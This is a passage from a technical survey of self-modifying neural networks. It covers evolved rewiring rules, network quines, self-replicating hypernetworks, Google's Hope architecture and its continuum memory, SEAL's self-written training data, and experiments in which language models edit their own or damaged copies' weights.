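Plantec and colleagues tested networks that started with random connections, with every permitted connection, or with few or none. They compared the full program with a version that could change only the network's weights.

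| Task | Result of adding structural change |
|---|---|
| CartPole | Good solutions, where weight change alone failed completely |
| Foraging | Higher average score, similar best score |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | No clear difference, but worse from a fully connected start |
| Pendulum (balancing with continuous control) | Solved in a few runs, only from a nearly empty start; never solved by weight change alone |

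Structural change helped most when the network had to adapt quickly or repeatedly. In CartPole, an untrained agent drops the pole after about 20 steps, so it has very little experience to learn from, although the network gets more time by keeping its connections and states between attempts. In the foraging task, food lies at one end of a row of five squares and has a 50% chance of switching ends whenever the environment resets. One evolved network grew connections to the output for the side with the food and removed connections to the opposite output. But weight changes can produce the same behaviour, which fits with the similar best scores.

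The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the version without structural change has 386 fewer trained numbers. Each result also comes from only five runs.

Spontaneous activity gave the CartPole networks some skill from their first attempt. Without it, networks that could succeed on the first attempt appeared only when evolution ran for 50,000 generations instead of 10,000. The networks changed mostly in a short period early in their lifetimes and hardly at all afterwards. Plantec and colleagues suggest that this may be a compromise between adaptability and stability. The early stop is also a reason not to expect open-ended growth from this kind of training, because a few attempts at balancing a pole don't reward further growth once a network can do it.

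A network that kept growing would also have to remain useful as it grew. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) trained a controller to preserve one behaviour while its neurons and connections developed. In some conditions, checking the behaviour at three stages of development was enough to preserve it. However, the researchers prescribed how the neurons developed, and the system learned only the connectivity that compensated for those changes.

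### Networks that produce their successors

A network can also leave itself intact and put its changes into a copy. This work starts from the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights. A layer has far more weights than outputs, so the network cannot output them all at once. Instead, it learns to return the value of one weight at a time, given that weight's position. The connections that read the position are random and fixed, and the network does not have to reproduce them.

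The network had 20,100 weights to predict. Gradient descent reduced the total squared error from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson then alternated training with "regeneration", replacing every weight with the network's own prediction of it. This reduced the total to 0.86, which is a typical error of about 0.0065 per weight. Regeneration without training drove all the weights towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero predicts them perfectly but can't do anything else.

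A second version also had to classify handwritten digits. It reached 90.41% accuracy, compared with 96.33% for the same network without the copying task. With further training, it classified digits better but copied itself much worse. Chang and Lipson did not test successive generations, but according to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, the copying errors that ruined early networks of this kind made quines lose their other skills. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that a quine does not truly replicate itself, because outside machinery still does the copying and training.

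In biology, copying errors are the source of new variation. Shvartzman and Ram (2024) used such errors to change a network's design in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*. Each network carries a 100-bit string that encodes its layers as program code. The network learns to classify digits and to copy such strings. It then copies its own string, and any errors become mutations in its offspring. Better classifiers have more offspring. The string also sets how much of the training effort goes into copying, so the mutation rate can evolve too.

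Shvartzman and Ram ran a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations, training about 6 million networks in all. Offspring inherited the design but not the weights, so each had to learn its tasks from scratch. A separate, frozen network translated the bits into code. To train that translator by gradient descent, the researchers replaced each bit with a number usually very close to 0 or 1, and rounded it afterwards.

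The networks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* pass on their weights instead. A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network. Here, each one reads a description of a small controller's architecture and generates the controller's weights, and the controller's score on a task becomes the hypernetwork's own score. The hypernetwork also reads a description of its own architecture and generates random changes for a copy of itself:

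$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{parent}} + r\,s + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, $s$ is a random sample whose spread the parent computes, $r$ is a mutation rate the parent also computes, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If $r$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.08 for some weight, that weight changes by 0.04 plus the noise. A descendant with a rate of 0.05 would change it by 0.004 for the same sample, again plus the noise. Because the weights that compute $r$ are inherited, selection can favour lineages that mutate by a suitable amount. The noise lets a lineage recover even if its rate has fallen to zero.

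The best third of the population survives, and each survivor has two offspring. In the first test, a CartPole variant, the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped after 600 generations and swapped back after 1,000. In all ten runs, the best hypernetworks regained a perfect score after both swaps, usually within a few generations. None of the five other evolutionary methods, two of which also adapt their mutation rates, did so consistently. Adaptive mutation may therefore not be the whole explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate what else mattered.

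Hypernetworks also recovered quickly from similar changes in LunarLander, in three runs. They learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk and scored above 2,000, where standing still scores about 1,000 and the best possible score is around 4,000. These controllers had between one and three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

Variation and inheritance thus happen inside the network, but an outside program still scores the candidates and discards the losers. A controller's weights do not change while it acts, so adaptation takes place over generations. The wiring of both networks also stays fixed. The researchers propose combining their method with developmental programs so that hypernetworks could eventually alter their own architecture.

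### What has kept these networks small

Rewiring can work in much larger networks when a person writes the rewiring rule and gradient descent trains the weights. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to a billion parameters this way. By default, their method removed some of the least important connections every 100 training steps and added the same number at random.

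At first, each round of rewiring made the loss jump because Adam made the first updates to new connections too large. Adam divides a running average of a weight's slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares. For a new connection, both averages start at zero. After one slope $g$ they are $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the first update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.16, times the intended step size, however small the slope. Long-trained weights usually move by less than the intended step. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by correcting the averages for each connection's age and raising each new connection's step size gradually over 10 steps. They also used larger steps overall to suit the sparser network.

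In a model with 350 million parameters and 10% of the connections active, perplexity was 28.96 with simple rewiring, 27.44 with fixed sparse wiring and 25.85 with the full method. The full method's lead over fixed wiring may come more from its larger steps than from rewiring, since rewiring with only the gentler start for new connections gave a perplexity of 27.67, slightly worse than fixed wiring. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 15.61 with the full method and 15.56 with an ordinary dense model.

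Learning the growth rule takes much more computation. One evolutionary run of the developmental program used 128 candidates, three trials each and 10,000 generations, or 3.84 million trials, for a network of at most 64 neurons. When Jia and Zhou gave an earlier developmental program only 2,000 trials, it fell well short on LunarLander, though the small number of trials may explain this more than the method does. Plantec and colleagues found it particularly difficult to train the wiring and weight rules together because each depends strongly on the other.

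The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. A program that considers every pair must check about 4,000 pairs per step for 64 neurons, and 100 million for 10,000 neurons. Hypernetworks have a similar problem, because their output layer must be able to generate all the weights of the largest layer they serve. A controller layer that connects 32 neurons to 32 others has 1,024 weights. If the hypernetwork's output layer takes 32 inputs, it needs 32,768 weights of its own, and the part that generates mutations must be able to produce that many numbers at once. For a controller layer of 1,000 by 1,000, an output layer with the same 32 inputs needs 32 million weights.

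Current hardware and software do little to speed up networks with scattered connections, so removing a connection may save memory without saving much time. Xiao and colleagues found that adding and removing connections in blocks, which suits the hardware better, raised the perplexity of their largest model by only about one point, even with fairly large blocks.

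## Hope, a language model that changes its update rule as it reads

Hope is a language model architecture from Google. It keeps its wiring fixed but changes its weights as it reads, including weights that control how it learns. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) trained versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the largest network in *Backpropamine*. The design builds on the self-referential weight matrix and has two parts. One part rewrites its own update rule. The other, the continuum memory, is a chain of layers that learn at different speeds. The best-known results on continual learning come from the continuum memory alone.

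### Learning at several speeds

Nested Learning is first of all a way of describing models. Behrouz and colleagues treat both a network and the optimiser that trains it as memories, whereas engineers usually treat them as two separate things. Each memory compresses a stream of data into a set of numbers and updates at its own speed.

For a single layer of weights $W$ with input $x$, one step of gradient descent is

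$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, u\, x^{\top}$$

where $u$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This has the same form as the fast-weight update in linear attention, with $x$ as the key and $-\eta u$ as the value. In effect, gradient descent stores under each input how far off the output was. Many optimisers also keep momentum, a running total of recent slopes, and use that total to change the weights. Momentum is then a second memory, and the data it stores are slopes instead of words.

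The framework sorts these memories into levels by how often they update. If the slow weights of a linear transformer update once per sequence of 1,000 tokens, its fast weights update 1,000 times as often. A standard transformer has only the two extremes. Its attention layers take in every new token, while its feedforward layers, which hold the knowledge from pre-training, never change afterwards. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new lasting memories. Hope adds levels that update at intermediate rates.

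Much of the paper's framework redescribes existing algorithms without changing what they do. It presents pre-training as in-context learning with the whole training set as the context, and it describes backpropagation as self-referential because the errors it stores depend on the current weights. The framework is valuable if it leads to better designs, and Hope is the main test of whether it does.

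### Five memories that update themselves

Hope's self-modifying part builds on Titans, an earlier architecture by three of the same researchers. Titans has a small network that serves as a memory and learns by gradient descent as the model reads. Matrices that stay fixed after training produce the keys, values and learning rates for it. In Hope, most of those matrices become memories too. For each token $x_t$, four memories generate the key, the value, the learning rate and the retention, which is the share of old contents to keep:

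$$k_t = M_k(x_t), \quad v_t = M_v(x_t), \quad \eta_t = M_\eta(x_t), \quad \alpha_t = M_\alpha(x_t)$$

A fifth memory, $M_{\text{mem}}$, stores the content, and the model reads from it with a query. Each of the five then produces a target for itself by processing the value, $\hat v_{\square,t} = M_\square(v_t)$, where the square stands for any of the five. If the memories are plain matrices, each of them updates as follows:

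$$M_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t\big(M_{\square,t-1}k_t - \hat v_{\square,t}\big)k_t^{\top}$$

The first term fades the memory's old contents and further reduces what it stores under the current key. The second is a gradient step that moves the memory's output for that key towards its target. Ordinary gradient descent lacks the further reduction, which Behrouz and colleagues added because neighbouring tokens are closely related. In Hope, the memories are two-layer networks, and the gradient of the squared error replaces the second term.

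Suppose every memory is a single number that multiplies its input, and ignore the normalisation that Hope applies to keys. The input is 1, and the memories start at 0.5 for the key, 2 for the value, 0.1 for the learning rate, 0.9 for retention and 3 for the content. The content memory's target is then 3 × 2 = 6, while its response to the key is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Its new value is

$$3 \times (0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.5^2) - 0.1 \times (1.5 - 6) \times 0.5 = 2.85$$

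The other four update by the same formula.

| Memory | Before | After one token |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Value | 2 | 1.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Retention | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Content | 3 | 2.85 |

The first token reduced the content by 5%. If the same token arrives again, it reduces the content by about 10%, to 2.56, because the learning rate, retention, key and value have all changed. In this sense, Hope changes its update rule as it reads.

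All five numbers fell by the same 5%, which is not a coincidence. *VisionHOPE*, the version for images, rearranges the update for matrix memories into

$$M_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}\,T_t, \qquad T_t = \alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top} - \eta_t (k_t - v_t)k_t^{\top}$$

The same matrix $T_t$ multiplies every memory, so each memory is always its trained starting state multiplied by one shared matrix that changes as the model reads. A memory that starts at zero stays at zero, however long the input. Five matrix memories therefore have much less freedom to change than five independent ones would. The two-layer networks in Hope do not follow this formula, so they may be able to change more independently.

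### What the network cannot change

As with the self-referential weight matrix, the outer loop trains the starting states, and people chose the form of the update. The outer loop also trains the query projection, the matrix that turns a token into a query. The paper describes this as the only projection that does not adapt, but its update formula includes a query memory, and one experiment measures the effect of fixing the query projection. *VisionHOPE* keeps it fixed throughout.

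People also chose how many levels there are and how often each one updates. In *Dynamic Nested Hierarchies*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) argue that this makes the hierarchy too rigid for data that keep changing. They propose adding a level when a measure of poor adaptation passes a threshold and removing levels that contribute little. People would still have to choose the measure and the thresholds.

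Google Research's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, describes Hope as having "infinite, looped learning levels". Hope does contain a loop, because its learning-rate memory helps set the rate at which that memory itself changes, but every pass through the loop uses the same formula. The inner loop also doesn't check whether the targets that the memories produce for themselves are good. The memories produce useful targets only to the extent that the outer loop found starting states that lead to them.

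### Updating in chunks

The model is slow to train with the update as written, because it cannot compute the key for token 101 until it has updated its memories on token 100. It must therefore process the tokens one at a time, which makes poor use of modern chips, since they are fast because they do many calculations at once.

Behrouz and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the text into chunks. For every token in a chunk, the model computes the key, value, learning rate, retention, target and gradient from the memories as they stood at the end of the previous chunk, so it can compute them all in parallel. It then combines them into an updated state, which it uses for the next chunk. The content memory has its own chunk size, and the other memories share a different one.

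As a result, self-modification lags behind the input. In the example with single numbers, two identical tokens in the same chunk would take the content memory from 3 to 2.72 instead of 2.56, because the second token would still use the old key, value, learning rate and retention. With chunks of 512 tokens, the 500th token in a chunk gets its key from a memory that has not yet been updated with the 499 before it. Hope also mixes each token with its nearest neighbours through a separate operation, which gives it some immediate local context. Smaller chunks reduce the lag but give up some of the parallel computation that makes large models affordable.

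### Keeping the loop stable

A network that generates its own learning rate can also make its updates grow out of control. If the value memory in the example starts at 10 instead of 2, the first token multiplies the memories by 1.35. Even if a limit holds retention at 0.9, a second identical token multiplies the other memories by about 2.0, because the key, the value and the learning rate have all grown.

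To prevent this, the researchers behind *VisionHOPE* limited the step size. Their main control computes a maximum step from the retention and the gap between the key and the value, then bends the network's chosen step $\eta_t$ smoothly towards it. Leaving out a small constant for numerical safety, the formula is

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\lVert k_t - v_t\rVert}, \qquad \bar\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\big(1 - e^{-\eta_t/\eta_{\max}}\big)$$

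The first limit hardly changes a step far below the maximum and reduces a large one to just under it. In the runaway example, the maximum is 0.1/9.5, or about 0.0105, and the first token multiplies the memories by 0.95 instead of 1.35. A second limit keeps the removal of old contents from overshooting. The researchers proved that with both limits, the overall size of a memory can never grow as the network scans an image.

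Without the main control, the calculation failed early in training. Removing the second limit did not affect accuracy, because that limit very rarely applied.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the memories can shrink but never grow back. This matters little in *VisionHOPE*, where they return to their starting states for each new image. A system learning from an endless stream would need another way to renew them.

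*VisionHOPE* also reports a direct test of self-modification. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with 22 million parameters classified 82.3% of images correctly. Freezing the key and value memories within each image lowered accuracy to 81.9%, freezing the learning-rate and retention memories instead lowered it to 82.0%, and freezing all four lowered it to 81.7%. The content memory kept learning in every case. Self-modification therefore added 0.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.7 points gained by scanning the image in four directions instead of one.

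The largest version scored 85.6%, compared with 85.5% for the best competing models of similar size. Its leads in detecting objects and labelling regions of an image were also mostly small, and it sometimes tied with a competitor. These results show that a self-modifying layer can work well in a practical vision system, but the layer has very little time to improve its own learning while it processes an image.

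### The continuum memory

In Hope, the output of the self-modifying part passes through the continuum memory, a chain of feedforward blocks that replaces the usual feedforward layer:

$$y_t = \mathrm{MLP}_K\big(\cdots \mathrm{MLP}_2(\mathrm{MLP}_1(o_t))\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the output of the self-modifying part, and each MLP is a small feedforward network. Block $\ell$ adds up its gradients over $C_\ell$ tokens and then makes one update. Over 8,192 tokens, blocks with intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens update 16 times, 4 times and once. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but overwrite what they learned sooner.

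Behrouz and colleagues expect this to reduce forgetting, because knowledge that one block has lost may survive in a slower one. That knowledge can return to the faster block if the slower levels help set that block's starting state. The paper describes two other arrangements. In one, each block learns the starting state of the next faster block, which resets at the end of its context. In the other, the blocks run in parallel and the model combines their outputs.

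Hope pairs a self-modifying part, which has an elaborate learning rule but little storage, with a continuum memory, which has much more storage but a simple rule. People choose the optimiser for the memory's blocks, such as gradient descent on next-word prediction, and the schedule on which the blocks learn. The network produces the errors but does not control how they change the weights, so the continuum memory is closer to continued training than to a network with its own learning rule.

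This simplicity lets engineers convert an existing model. They use its trained feedforward layers as the starting states of the blocks, which then update at different speeds. With learning rates near zero, the converted model behaves almost like the original.

### Results for the complete model

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and its competitors from scratch on the same kind of text. The table covers the models with 1.3 billion parameters, which were trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is averaged over two test sets, and accuracy over eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. The lower rows show experiments that removed or changed one component of Hope at a time. These appear to use the same model size, because the full model's perplexity in those rows matches its average in the main results.

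| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.8 | 53.4 |
| Titans | 13.5 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 12.2 | 58.0 |
| Hope without continuum memory | 13.0 | 57.3 |
| Hope with ordinary gradient descent in its memories | 13.4 | 56.5 |
| Hope with fixed key projection | 13.8 | 56.9 |
| Hope with fixed value projection | 13.9 | 55.1 |
| Hope with fixed query projection | 12.2 | 57.4 |

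Hope outperformed both comparison models. The best estimate of what its self-modifying part adds is the gap between Titans and a version of Hope without continuum memory. That gap is about 3% in perplexity and half a percentage point in accuracy, though part of it may come from Hope's changed gradient rule, which Titans does not use.

Fixing the key or value projection seems to hurt performance more, but these rows are harder to interpret. Titans has fixed projections throughout and no continuum memory, yet its perplexity is lower than Hope's with a single fixed projection. Hope's components evidently depend on one another, so removing one may also disrupt the rest, and the table cannot show how much each would contribute by itself. Fixing the query projection hardly affected perplexity, which supports leaving it out of the self-modification loop.

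Searching long texts is harder for Hope. To test this, the researchers hide one or more facts in irrelevant text and ask the model to retrieve them. The variant Hope-Attention replaces Hope's self-modifying part with ordinary attention, so it differs from the transformer only in its continuum memory. The scores are percentages for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Hidden item | Titans | Hope | Transformer | Hope-Attention |
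|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 100 |
| Number | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Long random identifier | 21.2 | 24.8 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| One of several keys | 8.2 | 14.8 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Several queries | 9.4 | 14.2 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| Several values | 8.2 | 11.4 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

Hope matched or beat Titans on every test, but the transformer did much better on all but the easiest. Like other fast weights, Hope's memories have a fixed size, and there is no way to tell in advance which details will be needed. Hope also adds the continuum memory, so the comparison with Titans does not isolate the effect of self-modification. Adding that memory to the transformer made little difference, apart from a large gain on passkeys.

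BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through long texts, gave a more favourable result. After fine-tuning on the task, Hope maintained its performance up to 10 million tokens, while Titans declined quickly beyond 1 million. Behrouz and colleagues attribute Hope's result to its continuum memory. Large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but they had not been fine-tuned for the task. Small models, including Hope, can also do much worse without fine-tuning.

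Hope also scored 100% on a set of artificial languages that test whether a model can keep track of a changing state. A transformer scored no more than 46.4% on one of these tasks, which is to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The self-referential weight matrix and an ordinary LSTM also scored 100% on all the tasks, so the result does not show that the tasks need self-modification. Hope's advantage over those two models is that it can train in parallel.

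### Results for the continuum memory alone

The class-incremental tests are the most relevant to continual learning. New categories arrive over time, and the model has to learn them without forgetting the old ones. The three datasets have 150 types of user request, 77 types of banking query and 70 Wikipedia topics. Behrouz and colleagues converted the feedforward layers of Llama-3 models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, into a continuum memory and trained the models on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models beat unconverted Llama models that had the same extra training and used in-context learning. They also beat a method that protects important weights and another that relies on an external learner.

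The paper calls these models Hope, but they still have Llama's ordinary attention and contain none of the five self-modifying memories. The tests provide good evidence that feedforward layers can usefully learn at several speeds, but no evidence about whether a network benefits from changing its own update rule.

In one experiment, the model learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in its context. When it learned them one after the other with ordinary in-context learning, it lost nearly everything it had gained. Each added level of memory reduced the loss, and with three added levels the model almost matched what ordinary in-context learning had achieved with only one language to learn. More levels also improved question answering on long documents, but more frequent updates to the slowest level hurt performance.

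### Reproductions and a proposed remedy

Two independent projects have rebuilt Hope from the paper. *HOPE*, an unofficial PyTorch version, notes that no official code or trained weights exist. Its model has 30.6 million parameters, reads raw bytes and takes about 7 GPU-hours to train. In *Nested Learning Reproduction*, kmccleary3301 implemented the update rules and checked them with software tests. By default, this version blocks the outer loop's gradient from passing through the changes the model makes as it reads. This keeps training stable, but the outer loop gets no direct information about how those changes affect later predictions. The projects show that others can build the mechanism, but a small model and software tests cannot confirm the results at 1.3 billion parameters.

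Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope has not solved catastrophic forgetting, which they see as a natural result of compressing new information into a network of limited size. In a later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue that Hope only postpones forgetting when it moves knowledge into slower blocks, because it uses the same fixed capacity and strengthens mainly what the model keeps recalling. They also warn that forgetting can occur when all the blocks update at once. With update intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, all the blocks update together every time the slowest one does.

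Their remedy is a separate "sleep" phase, in which the model takes in little or no new data. It activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then trains on examples it has generated. This work builds on the continuum memory but not on the self-modifying part.

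## Language models that edit their own trained weights

Hope needs a special architecture to change its weights as it reads, but an ordinary language model can help change its own weights by writing text and code. It can write training examples for itself, or write a program that changes its weight matrices directly. Neither approach needs an outer loop that backpropagates through a long series of weight changes, the step that makes learned optimisers so hard to train.

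### SEAL, which writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL. When the model receives a new text or puzzle, it writes a self-edit, which consists of training examples, training settings or both. A program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, which means giving it a short extra round of gradient descent. This is the inner loop. The outer loop tests the updated model and rewards the self-edit if the update helped:

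$$\theta' = \mathrm{FineTune}(\theta, \mathrm{SE}), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, SE is the self-edit and $r$ is the reward. The outer loop samples several self-edits, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to write more like them. Two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms were unstable. The loop avoids exploding gradients because it never computes how a small change in the self-edit would alter the result. But each trial means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds and yields a single number. One round of the knowledge experiment needed 750 trials and about six hours on two H100 chips.

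In that experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters read short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It listed the implications of each passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
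|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| With the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so the form of the data matters a great deal. After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's training data worked slightly better than data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. However, changing the prompt helped as much as the outer loop. Before any outer-loop training, the model reached 49.3% when Zweiger and colleagues prompted it for a "long list" of implications, and 49.4% when they prompted it to rewrite the passage in several ways. The outer loop still improved results with every prompt they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the best combination scored 55.6%.

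The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model with 1 billion parameters chose among ready-made ways of varying the example grids, such as rotating them. It also set its own learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens counted towards the loss. After the outer loop had trained it on 11 puzzles, the model produced five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20%) before the training. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-designed settings, which scored 100%. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can learn to choose good training settings, but it provides little evidence about harder puzzles.

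SEAL also forgets earlier material as it learns more. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in a row, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed. The outer loop had rewarded each update only for performance on the passage it came from. As one remedy, Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in performance on earlier tasks, which is close to how Irie and colleagues trained the self-referential matrix not to forget.

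The method also needs a set of questions and answers for every text the model learns from. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write these questions itself while the text is still in its context, but its reward would then depend on questions it wrote.

A self-edit could in principle be any program a system uses to update itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits contain only data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into weight changes. The model chooses its training data and, in the puzzle experiment, how fast it learns, but it cannot replace gradient descent with another learning rule.

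### Writing new values into the weights

More recent work edits weights without gradient descent. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to improve a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters at mathematics. The small model tended to repeat itself without reaching an answer. Astra traced the problem to particular weights and changed 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

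Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports two criticisms of this work. Matthew Honnibal called it misleading because it conflates reading raw numbers with running code to analyse them. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra took the same steps a human researcher would have. This counts against any claim of superhuman insight but matters less for self-modification, because a model that can do an ordinary researcher's work on another network's weights could perhaps do the same work on its own weights.

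In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, could edit its own weights. At the start of a session, the model receives its weights and its graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. It can run Python code up to 200 times to read the weights and write new values. It also has 20 forward passes, each of which is a batch of runs rather than the usual single run on one input. In these runs, the model answers practice problems or returns its hidden states, the activations that each layer passes to the next. The software refuses any code that computes gradients or runs an optimiser. The copy that does the editing keeps its original weights throughout, and its edits affect only the runs it requests.

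The graded answers pointed to a clear weakness. In the sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, about 80% of the practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct. In one session, the model looked for a difference between the two kinds of answer in its hidden states. It took the average state at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and over 20 that did not. The direction from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1, is $u$. It then weakened this direction in the two matrices $W$ through which layer 8 writes its output:

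$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

Suppose that $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and that, for some input, the matrix writes (4, 2) before the edit. The part of this output along $u$ has length 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the edit removes 5% of that length, or 0.2, so the matrix now writes (4, 2) − 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.88, 1.84). Outputs at right angles to $u$ do not change.

The model had first tried similar edits in later layers, where the two kinds of answer differ most, and nearly all of them made it worse. It found this out by means of a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems from the same random seeds. If $g^1_{ij}$ is 1 when the edited version gets the $j$-th answer to problem $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $g^0_{ij}$ is the same for the unedited version, the estimated effect of the edit over $m$ problems with $n$ answers each is

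$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g^1_{ij} - g^0_{ij}\big)$$

The estimated gain depends only on answers that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. In the last test of the layer-8 edit, which covered 39 problems with three answers each, 14 answers were right only with the edit and 4 only without it, so the estimated gain is (14 − 4)/117, or 8.5 percentage points. This estimate is noisy, partly because the same seed does not always reproduce the same answer. On 490 problems that no session had seen, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

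### Eight sessions with a final check

The larger gains came from a second set of sessions with an extra safeguard. After the model settled on an edit, the software compared the edited and unedited versions on 256 practice problems it had kept back. The model then saw the result and either submitted or withdrew the edit. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions.

| Session | Edit | Result of final check (points) | Accuracy on unseen problems (%) |
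|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | 57.8 |
| 2 | One direction changed in layer 63 | +6.6 | 61.3 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Decay rate raised in layer 62, withdrawn | +0.2 | – |
| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers, withdrawn | +0.2 | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | 63.8 |

The model kept no edits in five of the eight sessions. In three of those, every edit it tried failed the model's own tests, and in the other two it withdrew its edit after the final check. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 were highly significant, but the gain in session 1 could be due to chance.

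The best edit, in session 8, raised the time-step bias rather than weakening a direction. This bias helps set how quickly short-term memory fades in the 48 of the model's 64 layers that use a form of linear attention descended from DeltaNet. According to the model, raising it makes the memory fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit in session 2 did act on a direction, but with $\alpha$ = 5, which reverses the output along that direction and makes it four times as large.

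The final check poorly predicted how much an edit would help. It gave the same result for sessions 1 and 8, even though their gains on unseen problems were 0.5 and 6.6 points. The check had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the later evaluation had a limit of 16,384, which may explain part of the difference.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model fails to improve itself, it may be bad at editing, or it may have no fault that an edit could fix. To distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers about 200 times as large as the matrix's usual weights. The copy then solved none of 200 unseen problems. They gave the undamaged model the copy's weights and told it only that some of the values were corrupt.

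The model first focused on the earliest layers and made several edits that did not help. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped the weights in that matrix and in 19 undamaged ones at 15 times the median. Accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have given 55.0%, so the model found the fault but lowered accuracy by also capping the undamaged matrices. The repair carried over from text to six image benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

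The cap made the noise in the eight rows small enough for the rest of the network to tolerate, but it did not recover the lost weights, and the new values do not resemble the old ones. The fault also had to be unusually conspicuous, because noise of 20 or 60 times the usual size left the model about as accurate as before.

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of this task, in which agents repair networks other than their own. Each of 42 networks contains two or three faults designed to be hard to spot, and the agent does not know that anything is wrong. It has 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, without gradients. The best of 19 frontier models recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, but most models recovered between 10% and 38%. More time helped a lot. One model's recovery rose from 25% to 83% when it had two hours.

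The agents usually found the faults, but they often undid correct edits that had not yet improved the score. Any procedure that judges edits one at a time has this weakness. If a network has two faults and works only when both are fixed, fixing either one alone does not improve the score.

### Smaller models that broke themselves

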